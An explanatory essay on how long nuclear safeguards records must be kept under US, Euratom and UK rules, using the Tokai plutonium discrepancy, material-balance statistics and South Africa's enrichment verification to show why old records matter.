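A factory that makes rotor tubes in 2026 must report on that year's work to the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security by 31 January 2027. It must keep the documents until 31 January 2030, even if it files early. If it files late, on 15 April 2027 for example, it must keep them until 15 April 2030. A factory that files on time must therefore keep a production sheet from early January 2026 for about four years, and one from late December for a little over three.

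The IAEA has less than the full three years to ask about a company's records, because the US government first combines the companies' reports into a national declaration, due on 15 May under the Protocol. If the IAEA receives the rotor factory's figures on 15 May 2027, it has about two years and eight months before the factory may discard the supporting records. A request for clarification starts a new three-year period, but only for the documents that the factory uses in its answer.

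The rules are weaker for imports, because an American importer of listed equipment has to file a confirmation only when the Bureau asks for one, after a request from the IAEA. Until then the importer has no report to support, so section 786.2 does not require it to keep the purchase records. If the IAEA asks six years after delivery, the importer will have those records only if another law or its own practice led it to keep them.

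The choice of three years is modest evidence that Article 1 does not extend the five-year clause to these locations. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States told the other negotiators that it would treat the Protocol as an integral part of its safeguards agreement. Its regulators still did not adopt five years, so they presumably did not think the clause applied. But the United States is a nuclear-weapon state that accepts safeguards voluntarily, so its practice is weak evidence of what other states are required to do.

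In other respects the US rule is stricter than INFCIRC/153. Companies may replace originals with copies, but the copies must reproduce every mark on both sides of a paper document. The storage system must also record each change, who made it and when, in a form that nobody can later alter. The records must be at the location or accessible from it. If the location has a new owner who lacks the older records, the previous owner must make them available.

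Inspectors do not see everything in the files. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, they may not normally inspect:

- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- pricing, personnel or patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- research data, unless the company has reported them on the forms for declared research

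The leader of the accompanying US team can make an exception if access is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit. The exceptions for production and shipment data preserve access to the two kinds of record that Article 6 lists for factories. Inspectors may not take documents away without US permission.

Under section 786.3, which was still in the code's chapter on *Records and Recordkeeping* in August 2026, once the Bureau or another authorised US agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company needs that agency's written permission to destroy it. INFCIRC/153 has no such rule. However, the rule protects only records that a US agency has requested. If the IAEA raises a question but no US agency has yet asked the company for its records, the company may still destroy any whose three-year retention period has ended.

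## Euratom and national rules: keeping records as long as the material

In the European Union, plants must now keep records for as long as they hold the nuclear material and for at least five years afterwards. The rule comes from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same members as the EU and runs its own safeguards alongside those of the IAEA. The European Commission, the EU's executive, employs Euratom's inspectors and writes the rules for operators. Its current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, took effect on 6 July 2025.

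The regulation binds operators directly, whereas the five-year minimum in INFCIRC/153 reaches them only through national law or a licence.

### How Article 9(2) works

Under Article 9(2), operators must keep every record about nuclear material while "the nuclear materials are present in the installation" and for at least five years after they have gone, "unless agreed otherwise". An installation may be a reactor, fuel factory, reprocessing plant, store or waste site, or a university or company that holds only a small amount of material. In many countries outside the EU, small quantities protocols suspend the five-year rule for such small holders.

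Suppose a batch of fuel arrives at a plant in March 2026 and leaves in March 2046. If a five-year retention period ran from the ledger entry for the receipt, the operator could discard that record in March 2031 and hold the fuel for another 15 years without having to keep any evidence of what arrived. Article 9(2) instead requires the operator to keep the record until at least March 2051, so it will still exist when the fuel leaves and the next plant compares its own measurements with the shipper's figures.

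Long retention is particularly useful for plutonium because its composition changes in storage. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so if a batch contains 1,000 grams of it in 2026, about 380 grams will remain in 2046. Article 10 requires operating records to include the plutonium's isotopic composition and the date it refers to, if the plant records these for its own purposes. An inspector who has both can calculate how much plutonium has decayed and so tell decay from loss, which would be impossible with only the total weight from 2026.

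Article 10 also covers some records that INFCIRC/153 does not list. Operators must keep a list of items and their locations, descriptions of how staff investigated and resolved discrepancies, and, at bulk plants, the results of the tests used to accept a material balance. Inspectors may see the original operating records. Someone who reopens a balance decades later can check both the figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) and why the plant accepted it.

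Article 9(2) is less clear about which material must leave before the five years begin. "The nuclear materials" could mean the batch that a record describes or everything the plant holds. The IAEA's model regulation avoids this ambiguity by referring to the removal of all nuclear material. If the European period starts when the batch leaves, the operator in the example may discard the fuel's records in 2051. If it starts when the plant's whole stock has left, the operator must keep the records until five years after the plant is empty, which could be decades later.

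The choice would decide whether the rule helps with the miscalibrated tank described earlier and its 32 outgoing batches. The operator would still have to hold readings for only the last 20 batches if the period follows each batch, but for all 32 if it follows the whole stock. A period for the whole stock also suits bulk plants better, since batches lose their identity when staff mix them, and a tank's calibration doesn't belong to any one batch. But it would require a plant that runs for 50 years to keep all 50 years of its laboratory sheets.

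Under Article 8, the Commission adopts "particular safeguard provisions" for each larger installation after consulting the operator and the member state. These provisions must cover the procedures for keeping records.

The exception for cases where the parties have "agreed otherwise" is also vague, because Article 9(2) does not specify who has to agree or whether they may shorten the period as well as lengthen it. In the 26 member states without nuclear weapons, they could not shorten it below the five-year minimum in the safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But on the least demanding reading, that minimum runs from the date of each entry, so an agreed exception could allow the fuel's receipt record to be discarded in 2031.

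### Why the Commission changed the rule

The previous rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005), required operators to keep records "for a period of at least five years". Like INFCIRC/153, they did not specify when the period began.

The European Commission barely explained the change. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes the article as "slightly revised" and its retention times as "clarified". The proposal also lists the lessons of the Commission's evaluation of the old rules, completed in 2022. These include simpler rules for small holders, better use of digital technology, and provisions suited to decommissioning and geological disposal, but nothing on record retention.

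For a plant that holds fuel for 20 years, the retention period rises from five years to 25, which is a large change to describe as a clarification. That description makes more sense given another duty in the 2005 regulation, which required operators to be able to substantiate their declarations from their records. A plant that lists a batch in its 2040 stock-take may need the 2026 measurement to justify the weight. The Commission may therefore have believed that operators already had to keep the records of any material still on site, even after the five-year minimum had passed.

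Decommissioning may also have been a factor. In the draft attached to the European Commission's (2023) proposal, the last five years of record retention began when the material was no longer in the "installation or decommissioned installation". The final version omits decommissioned installations. Mentioning them added little, because the regulation defines an installation as decommissioned only after all safeguarded material has gone.

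The Commission consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities for the evaluation, but did not carry out an impact assessment of the new regulation. Its proposal contains no estimate of what longer retention would cost.

The 2023 draft had no exception for other agreements. It first appeared during talks among the member states, and was in the compromise text of 5 June 2024 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2024). The accompanying note gives no reason for it. Perhaps some governments wanted to spare operators from storing large archives, or wanted room for special cases such as repositories. A Council note dated 14 June 2024 states that Commission guidelines will clarify certain operational points for operators. The guidelines could usefully specify who may agree to an exception and how short the period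 may then be.

Article 9(2) does not distinguish between new and old records, so it appears to cover those that operators already had when the regulation took effect. Operators may already have discarded other records, as the old minimum allowed. An operator that received fuel in 2015 could have thrown away the receipt record in 2020, five years before the new rule applied.

### The United Kingdom

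British operators followed the 2005 regulation until the United Kingdom left the Euratom system. They now follow *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which took effect at the end of 2020. Regulation 6(4) requires operators to keep each piece of information for at least five years from the day they first record it.

Britain and the EU therefore started from the same vague rule and moved in opposite directions. A British operator may discard the receipt record in the example in 2031, although the fuel will stay at the plant for another 15 years. The British rule is easier to apply because staff only have to check a record's date, while a European operator must also know whether the material is still there. But regulation 6(4) requires British operators to substantiate the information they give the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, so an operator that will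 still be reporting the fuel in 2040 would be unwise to discard the record in 2031.

### The United States

American law contains both approaches. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which implements the US safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The NRC's *§ 75.24 Retention of records* requires operators to keep their accounting and operating records for at least five years but doesn't specify when that period starts. In the 2014 edition of the Code, the lists of required records closely follow paragraphs 56 to 58 of INFCIRC/153.

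The NRC amended the section in 2018 but kept the five-year retention period. It added a requirement that operators keep certain requests made under other sections of Part 75, and the related documents, until the NRC ends their licence or they no longer have nuclear material, whichever is later. A plant may therefore have to keep these requests for decades longer than its measurement records. *§ 75.24 Retention of records*, in the government's online edition of the code (the eCFR), still had the five-year rule in June 2026.

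Part 74 covers domestic accounting for plutonium and enriched uranium, whether or not the IAEA inspects the plant. According to the eCFR, a licensee must keep records of receipts and physical inventories for as long as it has the material and for three years afterwards. It must keep records of transfers to others, and any records for which no other rule sets a period, until the NRC ends its licence. The eCFR's *§ 40.61 Records* applies the same periods to receipts and transfers of natural uranium and other source material.

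The longer period for transfers makes sense because staff can remeasure a batch while it is on site, but after it leaves they have only their records and the receiver's reports.

The American rule for spent fuel stores is similar to the European one. Section 72.72, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires operators to keep records while the fuel is in storage and for five years after it leaves. The records must include each item's seal number and location, and every movement of a fuel assembly or storage canister within the site.

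The table applies these rules to the batch that arrives in March 2026 and leaves in March 2046, assuming that the five-year retention period in Part 75 runs from the date of each entry.

| Rule | Operator may discard the receipt record | Operator may discard the shipping record |
|---|---|---|
| UK regulations | 2031 | 2051 |
| US Part 75 (IAEA safeguards) | 2031 | 2051 |
| US Part 74 (domestic accounting) | 2049 | When the licence ends |
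| US Part 72 (spent fuel stores) | 2051 | 2051 |
| Euratom, if the period follows each batch | 2051 | 2051 |
| Euratom, if the period follows the whole stock | Five years after the plant is empty | Five years after the plant is empty |

The accounting duties in Part 75 add to the domestic ones, so an American reactor operator that discarded the receipt record in 2031 could comply with Part 75 and still break Part 74. However, Chanrobles' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* shows that the retention periods in Part 74 do not apply to licensees under four other sections, who follow separate record rules. These licensees include uranium enrichment plants, where old measurements are especially useful.

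### Geological repositories

Operators of geological repositories place spent fuel in tunnels several hundred metres underground, which they eventually seal. Regulation 2025/974 counts a repository as an installation and defines disposal as placing material there without the intention of retrieving it. Because the material never leaves, the final five years of the retention period would never begin, and the operator would have to keep the records indefinitely.

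This duty might end in one way, which is for the site to be decommissioned and so stop being an installation. That can happen once the site holds no material still subject to Euratom safeguards. A site holding certain waste may qualify if the authorities terminate safeguards on that waste. But according to *Long-Term Information Management (LTIM) of Safeguards Data at Repositories* (Haddal, 2016), IAEA policy is to continue safeguards on spent fuel after the repository is sealed, for as long as the state's agreement remains in force.

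At an ordinary plant, staff can measure the stock again if they doubt a recorded figure. Nobody can do that in a sealed repository, so the physical inventory is only a copy of the book inventory, and a MUF of zero does not show that all the material is still there. Haddal, who wrote the study at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, expected safeguards at repositories to rely almost entirely on containment and surveillance. The measurements made before a canister goes underground will probably be the last of its contents unless someone digs it up.

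Haddal found no agreed period for keeping repository records, no guidelines on which safeguards data to preserve, and no widely accepted plan for a record system lasting hundreds or thousands of years. The IAEA's general requirements for these records dated from 1997, and no repository for high-level waste was yet operating to serve as a model. Euratom had asked for data on all the buried material to be preserved throughout the "entire timescale" of a project, and had suggested scanning the tunnels in three dimensions.

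The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority had proposed a more specific list in 2011. It included the design and position of each canister, the amount of material inside with its uncertainty, and how the material's heat and radiation would change over time. The uncertainties would be essential if someone later opened a canister and found slightly less plutonium than the file recorded. The IAEA also wanted information on old mines in the area and on nearby buildings that could be used for covert activities, presumably because someone might try to tunnel in.

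Haddal recommended keeping digital and physical copies, both at the repository and elsewhere, and reviewing the records every five to ten years, or 10 to 20 times over a century. Files can be repaired or copied at each review, but someone could also throw away the wrong one. Haddal also favoured a short "Key Information File" with the most important safeguards data and the history of decisions about the site, so that later readers would not have to search the whole archive.

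The 2025 regulation goes somewhat beyond what Haddal found, since it sets a retention rule and includes a questionnaire on repository design. But Article 9 makes the operator responsible for keeping the records and names no successor, and a company that runs a repository may not exist a century after sealing it. The Commission and the member state could perhaps use the exception for other agreements to transfer the files to a national archive, which would be more likely to survive that long.

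Whoever keeps the files must also be able to read them. Haddal warned that hardware and software could become obsolete and leave digital records unreadable, and that relying on shared network drives increased this risk. This can happen within decades. Few offices today could read the magnetic tapes specified for accounting reports in the 1979 draft arrangements for the United Kingdom. Article 9(3) requires operators to provide records electronically if they keep them in that form, but it does not require them to convert old files or to test whether these still open. An operator could preserve a 2026 database until 2051 and no longer have a machine or program to read it. The operator would then probably fail in its duty to substantiate its declarations, but inspectors might not discover the problem until they asked for the file.

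## Japan's Tokai plant: working back through decades of plutonium records

An ordinary safeguards audit covers the period since the last inspection. Under paragraph 72 of INFCIRC/153, inspectors may check that the state's reports agree with the plant's records, verify the amount and location of nuclear material, and investigate possible causes of material unaccounted for (MUF) and shipper/receiver differences. Paragraph 74 lets them use the plant's records and their own measurements for this. At the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, the search for causes eventually went back 25 years, to the start of operations.

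### The steps of an audit

The plant in the earlier example began a period with 100.0 kg of plutonium, received 50.0 kg and shipped 48.0 kg. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's ledger, entry by entry. If a batch appears in only one of them, the cause may be a typing error or an attempt to hide a shipment.

Inspectors then compare the ledger with the papers behind it, such as weighing slips, laboratory sheets and signed delivery receipts, and with the plant's operating records. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the IAEA used these readings several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's declarations. The operator owned the recorders and nobody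 had authenticated their data, but a falsifier would have had to alter several charts consistently.

Next, the inspectors update the book inventory by taking the figure they established at the previous inspection and adding or subtracting every change the documents support, which gives 102.0 kg here. Because each update builds on the last, inspectors normally have no reason to reopen older periods.

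For the physical stock, the staff hand over a list of every item on hand. Suppose 50 kg is in the tank and the other 51.7 kg is in 50 cans of powder. Measuring every can precisely would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random, using a formula in the IAEA's glossary:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cans, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the IAEA will accept, and D is the number of cans that someone would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. With 50 cans of about 1 kg each, D is 8. If β is 10%, the sample size n is 12.5, so inspectors measure 13 cans. The formula assumes that a measurement always detects a falsified can, which is reasonable if the can is empty. But a thief could also take 160 grams from every can, so inspectors measure some of the sampled cans more precisely.

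The closing stock of 101.7 kg gives a MUF of 0.3 kg. A thief could empty a can without changing the records, in which case the ledger and the stock list would still agree and the MUF would not change. To guard against this, inspectors also compare their own measurements with the operator's figures for the same items. A thief could instead let the stock-take record the shortage and hope that it passes for measurement error. The missing plutonium would then be part of the MUF, and inspectors would have to judge whether the MUF was too large to be explained by measurement error.

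If it is, they look for a cause: an arithmetic mistake, a bad calibration, powder in a filter, or waste that left without being properly measured. If they find one, they usually have to correct an old entry.

### How large a MUF is too large

The standard error of MUF measures how far MUF would typically differ from zero through measurement error alone. Operators calculate it by combining the uncertainties of all the measurements in the balance. If it is 0.5 kg at the example plant, that is about half a percent of the book inventory, in line with what the IAEA expects when a plant that makes plutonium fuel closes its balance. The IAEA expects 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

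If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF will be within two standard errors of zero, or 1.0 kg either way, about 95% of the time. It will be within three standard errors, or 1.5 kg, about 99.7% of the time. A MUF of 0.3 kg is 0.6 standard errors, so measurement error alone could explain it.

Every false alarm requires an investigation, so the IAEA generally sets the alarm threshold high enough to keep the probability of a false alarm low, at 1% for example. But a higher threshold also makes real losses harder to detect. If someone removes 1.0 kg from this plant and the threshold is 1.5 kg, the chance of an alarm is only about 16%.

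Suppose the plant reports a MUF of 0.3 kg every year for ten years, each with a standard error of 0.5 kg. No single year looks suspicious, but the total is 3.0 kg. Whether that total is suspicious depends on how the errors in different years are related.

| Errors over the ten years | Combined standard error | 3.0 kg in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each year | √10 × 0.5 = 1.6 kg | 1.9 |
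| One calibration bias for five years, then another | √2 × 2.5 = 3.5 kg | 0.8 |
| One calibration bias throughout | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 kg | 0.6 |

If the errors are independent, the total is just short of the two-error threshold. But the chance of ten positive results in a row would then be about one in a thousand, so something has probably pushed the figures the same way each year, either a biased instrument or a steady loss of plutonium.

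Old calibration records help to decide between them. A shared bias is plausible if the plant used one calibration curve for its outgoing tank throughout, but much less so if staff recalibrated the tank every year against fresh standards. A careful recalibration may also reveal the size and direction of the bias. If the old curve understated shipments by 0.3 kg a year, correcting them removes the whole 3.0 kg gap, but if it overstated them by the same amount, the true gap is 6.0 kg.

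A shared bias is therefore a possible explanation, but it is not reassuring by itself. The combined standard error is 5.0 kg, so a theft of 8 kg over the ten years would have moved the total by only 1.6 standard errors. An operator who blames a bad instrument is also admitting that the accounts could easily have missed the loss of a significant quantity.

The table simplifies how errors accumulate across several balances. When someone adds up ten balances, each stock-take in between appears once as a closing stock and once as an opening stock, so its error cancels. The total depends only on the first stock, the last stock and every transfer in or out. The most useful old records for a ten-year total are therefore those of receipts, shipments and waste, and waste turned out to be the largest part of the Tokai problem.

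### The 206 kg at Tokai

The Tokai plant, about 100 km north of Tokyo, separated plutonium from the spent fuel of power reactors. It could process around 100 tonnes of fuel a year. While it was running, the IAEA kept an inspector there on each of three shifts.

In January 2003 Japan's government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the shortfall as enough for 25 nuclear bombs. The arithmetic is right, since 206 kg is nearly 26 significant quantities, but the description holds only if all the plutonium had existed and someone could have taken it.

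The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF, and it accumulated from 1977 to the end of September 2002. It was the total plutonium that reactor operators had calculated was in their spent fuel, minus the total that the Tokai plant measured. The operators used computer codes to calculate how much plutonium had formed, without measuring it, and sent that figure with the fuel. Workers at Tokai cut up the fuel, dissolved it and filtered the solution before measuring the plutonium in a calibrated vessel called the input accountability tank.

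*再処理施設を対象とする保障措置*, an entry in the Japanese online nuclear encyclopaedia ATOMICA, shows where this comparison fitted into Tokai's accounts. The plant had three material balance areas and calculated the shipper/receiver difference in the first, the spent fuel storage area, where each fuel assembly was one batch. A discrepancy could arise there if the reactor's calculation was too high, if plutonium decayed while the fuel waited in storage, or if some plutonium left the process before reaching the tank.

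### Accounting for 147 kg

A joint working group of Japan's government, the IAEA and the plant's operator, then the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute, investigated the difference. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT) dated 1 April 2003, contains the final figures.

| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original difference | 206 | Reactor calculations and input tank measurements |
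| Stuck to pieces of fuel cladding | −12 | Neutron measurements of the cladding waste |
| Decayed before measurement, in the years before 1994 | −29 | Recalculation |
| Entered liquid waste without passing through the input tank | −106 | Analysis of the waste tanks; evaluation of waste already sent for vitrification |
| Remaining difference | 59 | |

The largest correction was for undissolved fine particles. The plant's filters caught them, and the liquid used to wash the filters carried them to the high-level waste tanks by a route that bypassed the input tank. With improved analysis, the working group found 94 kg of plutonium in the waste tanks. It attributed another 17 kg to waste already sent to be turned into glass. The ministry gave the total as 110 kg because of rounding, and subtracted 4 kg that had passed through the input tank and entered the waste later in the process.

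The plant had more plutonium in its waste than its records showed, and most of the "missing" material had been on site all along. Inspectors had seen a similar problem at Karlsruhe. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator there filtered samples before analysing them, so the laboratory never measured the plutonium in the undissolved particles.

Plutonium-241 decays at a known rate while fuel waits in a storage pond, so the decay correction needed no new measurement of plutonium. From 1994 the plant excluded these losses from the difference, but nobody had calculated them for the earlier years.

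The operator developed a monitor with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to measure the plutonium on cladding. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which later operated the plant, reports in *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency* that the monitor counts neutrons from curium-244. Software then converts the count into an amount of plutonium, using a ratio from a computer code that models how the fuel burned.

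The 12 kg is the least independent of the three corrections, because the monitor depends on a calculation of what the fuel contains, and errors in reactor calculations were a suspected cause of the 206 kg. Ehinger and Johnson add that specialists still disagreed about whether the ratio found in dissolved fuel also held for the residue on the cladding. But even if the 12 kg were wrong by half, the overall result would hardly change.

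Of the 147 kg, 118 kg came mainly from examining waste, much of which was still at the plant, and 29 kg from recalculation. If Tokai had disposed of its liquid waste elsewhere, the working group would have had far less evidence. Paper records mattered too, though MEXT does not list the files that the group used. Calculating the decay requires knowing or estimating each batch's isotopic composition, the date to which the reactor's figure applied and the date when the plant measured the solution. Rebuilding the total also requires the reactor's figure and the tank result for every batch since 1977.

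The operator could have discarded records made before 1998 under the least demanding reading of the five-year rule. That would have removed the supporting data for roughly the first 20 years of a 25-year discrepancy.

Press coverage of the result was a little misleading. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. Calculation errors may well explain much of the remaining 59 kg, but the largest correction was for real plutonium in a waste tank.

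### The IAEA's response and the remaining 59 kg

The IAEA already knew that Tokai's waste figures were wrong. It had agreed with Japan in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste, and in 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, the IAEA, the authorities and the operator worked on better ways to prepare and analyse samples.

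After the January 2003 announcement, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said the agency "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted" (UN News, *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*). The IAEA acknowledged that the measurement of plutonium going to waste had been inadequate, and expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own data. It later confirmed that the final figures were reasonable.

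The IAEA's own samples are important because a state hiding a diversion could offer much the same explanations. The IAEA's glossary lists discarded waste, decay and corrections to old declarations as entries that can bring MUF to a convenient value if nobody verifies them. The same method would work on a shipper/receiver difference. The 106 kg is credible largely because inspectors had sampled the tanks themselves and found the operator's figures wrong five years before the public announcement.

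The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but only about 0.9% of the plutonium Tokai had processed. MEXT judged this amount reasonable given the measurement and calculation errors involved.

Applying the ten-year example to Tokai shows what that judgement requires. The plant had extracted about 6,890 kg of plutonium in 25 years, or an average of 276 kg a year. Suppose each year's comparison had a standard error of 1%, or 2.8 kg. If the errors were independent, the combined standard error would be about 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four times as much. If the same bias affected all 25 years, the combined standard error would be 69 kg, and 59 kg would be less than one standard error. The 1% is only a rough guide, since it is the IAEA's figure for a plant's own balance, and reactor calculations are probably less accurate. Still, the ministry's conclusion is much easier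 to accept if the errors were mostly systematic.

According to Ehinger and Johnson, studies of Tokai's historical data found biases specific to each type of reactor. Finding them required a long run of old figures, sorted by the reactor the fuel came from, because the pattern would not have been visible in one or two batches.

The IAEA then stopped relying on the reactors' calculations in its evaluation at Tokai. Instead it compares data from the fuel factory with data from the reprocessing plant. This removes the weakest figures, which inspectors could not verify, but depends on older ones. Fuel may spend several years in a reactor and several more in a storage pond, so the factory's measurements can be more than five years old by the time a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel.

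None of this proves that all of the 59 kg was an error. The IAEA's confidence that nobody had diverted plutonium also drew on seals, cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits under the Additional Protocol. A thief would also have had to remove the material before it reached the input tank, when it was still in intensely radioactive fuel, and then separate the plutonium elsewhere, which is a strong argument against diversion but does not come from the accounts.

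The ministry also conceded that the correction had taken too long and promised to act faster in future. The delay had several causes. Ehinger and Johnson write that safeguards had not been a priority when Japan built the plant, and that the IAEA did not understand its operations well enough. An improvement plan begun in 1987 initially listed 28 needs and took about ten years. The operator also did not provide reliable error estimates, which was a major problem because nobody can calculate a trustworthy standard error without them.

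Tokai had an earlier plutonium scare in 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials, under criticism from a US-based group, had admitted finding 70 kg (154 pounds) of plutonium as dust in 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. This hold-up was unrelated to the 206 kg, but it was another case in which the accounts had not properly captured a large quantity of plutonium that was physically present.

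Japan is now decommissioning the reprocessing plant. *Analysis of Uranium, Plutonium and Fission Product Nuclides in Process Solution* (Yamamoto, Horigome and colleagues, 2025) describes how workers flushed the remaining nuclear material out of the main process, finishing in February 2024. The quantities they recovered could be compared with old estimates of hold-up, but they cannot explain the 59 kg, which concerns fuel before it reached the input tank.

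### Whether large plants can balance their books

Critics of reprocessing object more broadly that measurement error at a large plant exceeds the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA concedes much of this in its glossary, where it states that the probability of detecting a diversion through MUF is low when a plant has a very large stock or throughput.

Measurement error became a pressing problem with Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about eight times as much as Tokai. At Tokai's average yield of just under 7 kg per tonne, that much fuel contains about 5,500 kg of plutonium. A standard error of 1% would be 55 kg, or nearly seven significant quantities of 8 kg each. Suppose the IAEA closes one balance a year and raises an alarm if material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds two standard errors, or 110 kg. If someone removed one significant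 quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 3%, compared with about 2% if nothing were missing.

One response is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, current data on the material in process, so inspectors can draw up a balance about every month. For one month at Rokkasho, the same 1% uncertainty would be 4.6 kg, and the same test would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about 40% of the time. This is a large improvement, but monthly balances work much less well against gradual theft. Someone who took 8 kg in equal amounts over a year would add less than 0.7 kg to each month's MUF. Adding up the twelve months helps only if the errors are mostly random, because a bias shared by every month brings the annual uncertainty back to 55 kg.

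Near-real-time accountancy was also hard to put into practice. Researchers had studied it at Tokai since 1978, but the IAEA did not adopt it there until 1991. Plant staff had to declare the contents of a running process at one agreed moment and estimate what was in the pipes, pumps and evaporators. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the results needed regular interpretation and follow-up.

A second reply is that inspectors have other safeguards besides the balance. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission discussed Rokkasho in a forum called LASCAR. They recommended frequent balances, seals and cameras wherever possible, automatic monitoring of the process, protection against tampering with the operator's instruments, and a laboratory on site. A thief would then have to get plutonium past the monitors and cameras as well as hide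 the loss in the measurement error. Ehinger and Johnson were optimistic about the result, but reported that some of these measures cost more and were technically harder than the forum had expected.

This reply makes a persuasive case for the safeguards system as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection to the accounts. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of reprocessing, points out that material balances remain the core of IAEA safeguards despite seals and surveillance. If a camera fails or someone questions an old seal, inspectors have to rely on measurement, which cannot rule out the loss of 8 kg at a plant of this size.

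Better measurement can still narrow the gap. A committee in Japan later studied why calculated and measured plutonium differ for fuel sent to Rokkasho, as the Atomic Energy Society of Japan described in a 2014 article. At Rokkasho, the IAEA took part in calibrating nearly 100 vessels that mattered for safeguards, and inspectors followed three full calibration runs for the most important ones.

Tests before the plant handled plutonium also exposed a fault in the input accountability tank. Air bubbles collected under metal sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorted the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. If nobody had noticed, the readings used to calculate every batch's plutonium would have been suspect from the first day, much as in the example with a constant bias.

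Workers often set up the calibration equipment inside cells later sealed for operation, and the measurements are hard to repeat once the cells are radioactive. Ehinger and Johnson therefore recommend calibration systems that stay usable for a plant's whole life, and long-term databases of how each vessel was built. Without such a system, the original calibration file may be the only good evidence of what a tank's readings mean.

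## South Africa: checking past uranium enrichment from operating records

In South Africa, the IAEA had to check about fifteen years of uranium enrichment at a plant that had closed before its inspectors first saw it. This differed from Tokai, where inspectors re-examined the records of a plant they already knew well.

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and the uranium core of a seventh by November 1989, when its government decided to end the programme. Workers took the weapons apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium. The state arms company, ARMSCOR, returned the last of it to the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) on 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September.

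South Africa disclosed none of this at the time. Its initial report, submitted in October 1991, listed the nuclear material it held but did not mention that some of it came from weapons. Stumpf, who headed the AEC, argued that the treaty applies only going forward and that his country had no duty to reveal a programme it had already dismantled (Stumpf, 1995). In *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, IAEA safeguards officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) agreed that the state did not have to explain how the material had been used, but it did have to declare all of it, whenever it was made.

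Every later account would start from the inventory in South Africa's initial report, so any material South Africa had left out of that report would be missing from those accounts too. For this reason, four days after the agreement took effect, the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the Director General to verify that the inventory was complete.

### The records that inspectors obtained

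The two plants that mattered most were the pilot enrichment plant, or Y Plant, and the larger Z Plant. The Y Plant started up in stages from the end of 1974 and made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. The Z Plant made only low enriched uranium, for the Koeberg power station.

The AEC first offered the Y Plant's operating records, but the IAEA's team of senior inspectors did not think these were enough, according to the agency's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa then agreed to supply the Y Plant's accounting records, the Z Plant's operating and accounting records, information on past flows of nuclear material, including imports, and the AEC's own yearly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF). It also supplied data on the Y Plant's electricity consumption, which went back only to 1980.

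The team had too many records to read in full, so it checked a random selection for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. The closer look makes sense because someone hiding output could record a working month as a stoppage. One such period began in August 1979, when a chemical reaction in the process gas shut the Y Plant down. According to Stumpf, the plant was running again in April 1980 but produced no highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Such a plant needs time to build up its enrichment from one end to the other, but the second start-up took fifteen months, compared with about ten for the first, so an inspector would want evidence of what the plant was doing.

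The team also questioned AEC officials about the records, and after South Africa disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993, it could interview people who had worked on the programme. Inspectors also measured the declared stocks in the ordinary way. In 1992 they checked the physical inventories of all the plants at nearly the same time, which guards against material being moved between plants and counted twice.

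### Balancing the uranium-235

An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. It does not create or destroy uranium-235, so what goes in must equal what comes out:

F × xF = H × xH + L × xL + T × xT + losses

F, H, L and T are the weights of the feed, the highly enriched product, the low enriched product and the tails. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. Inspectors can measure the products directly. If the feed and tails figures are accurate, they can calculate how much highly enriched uranium there should be and compare that amount with the stock.

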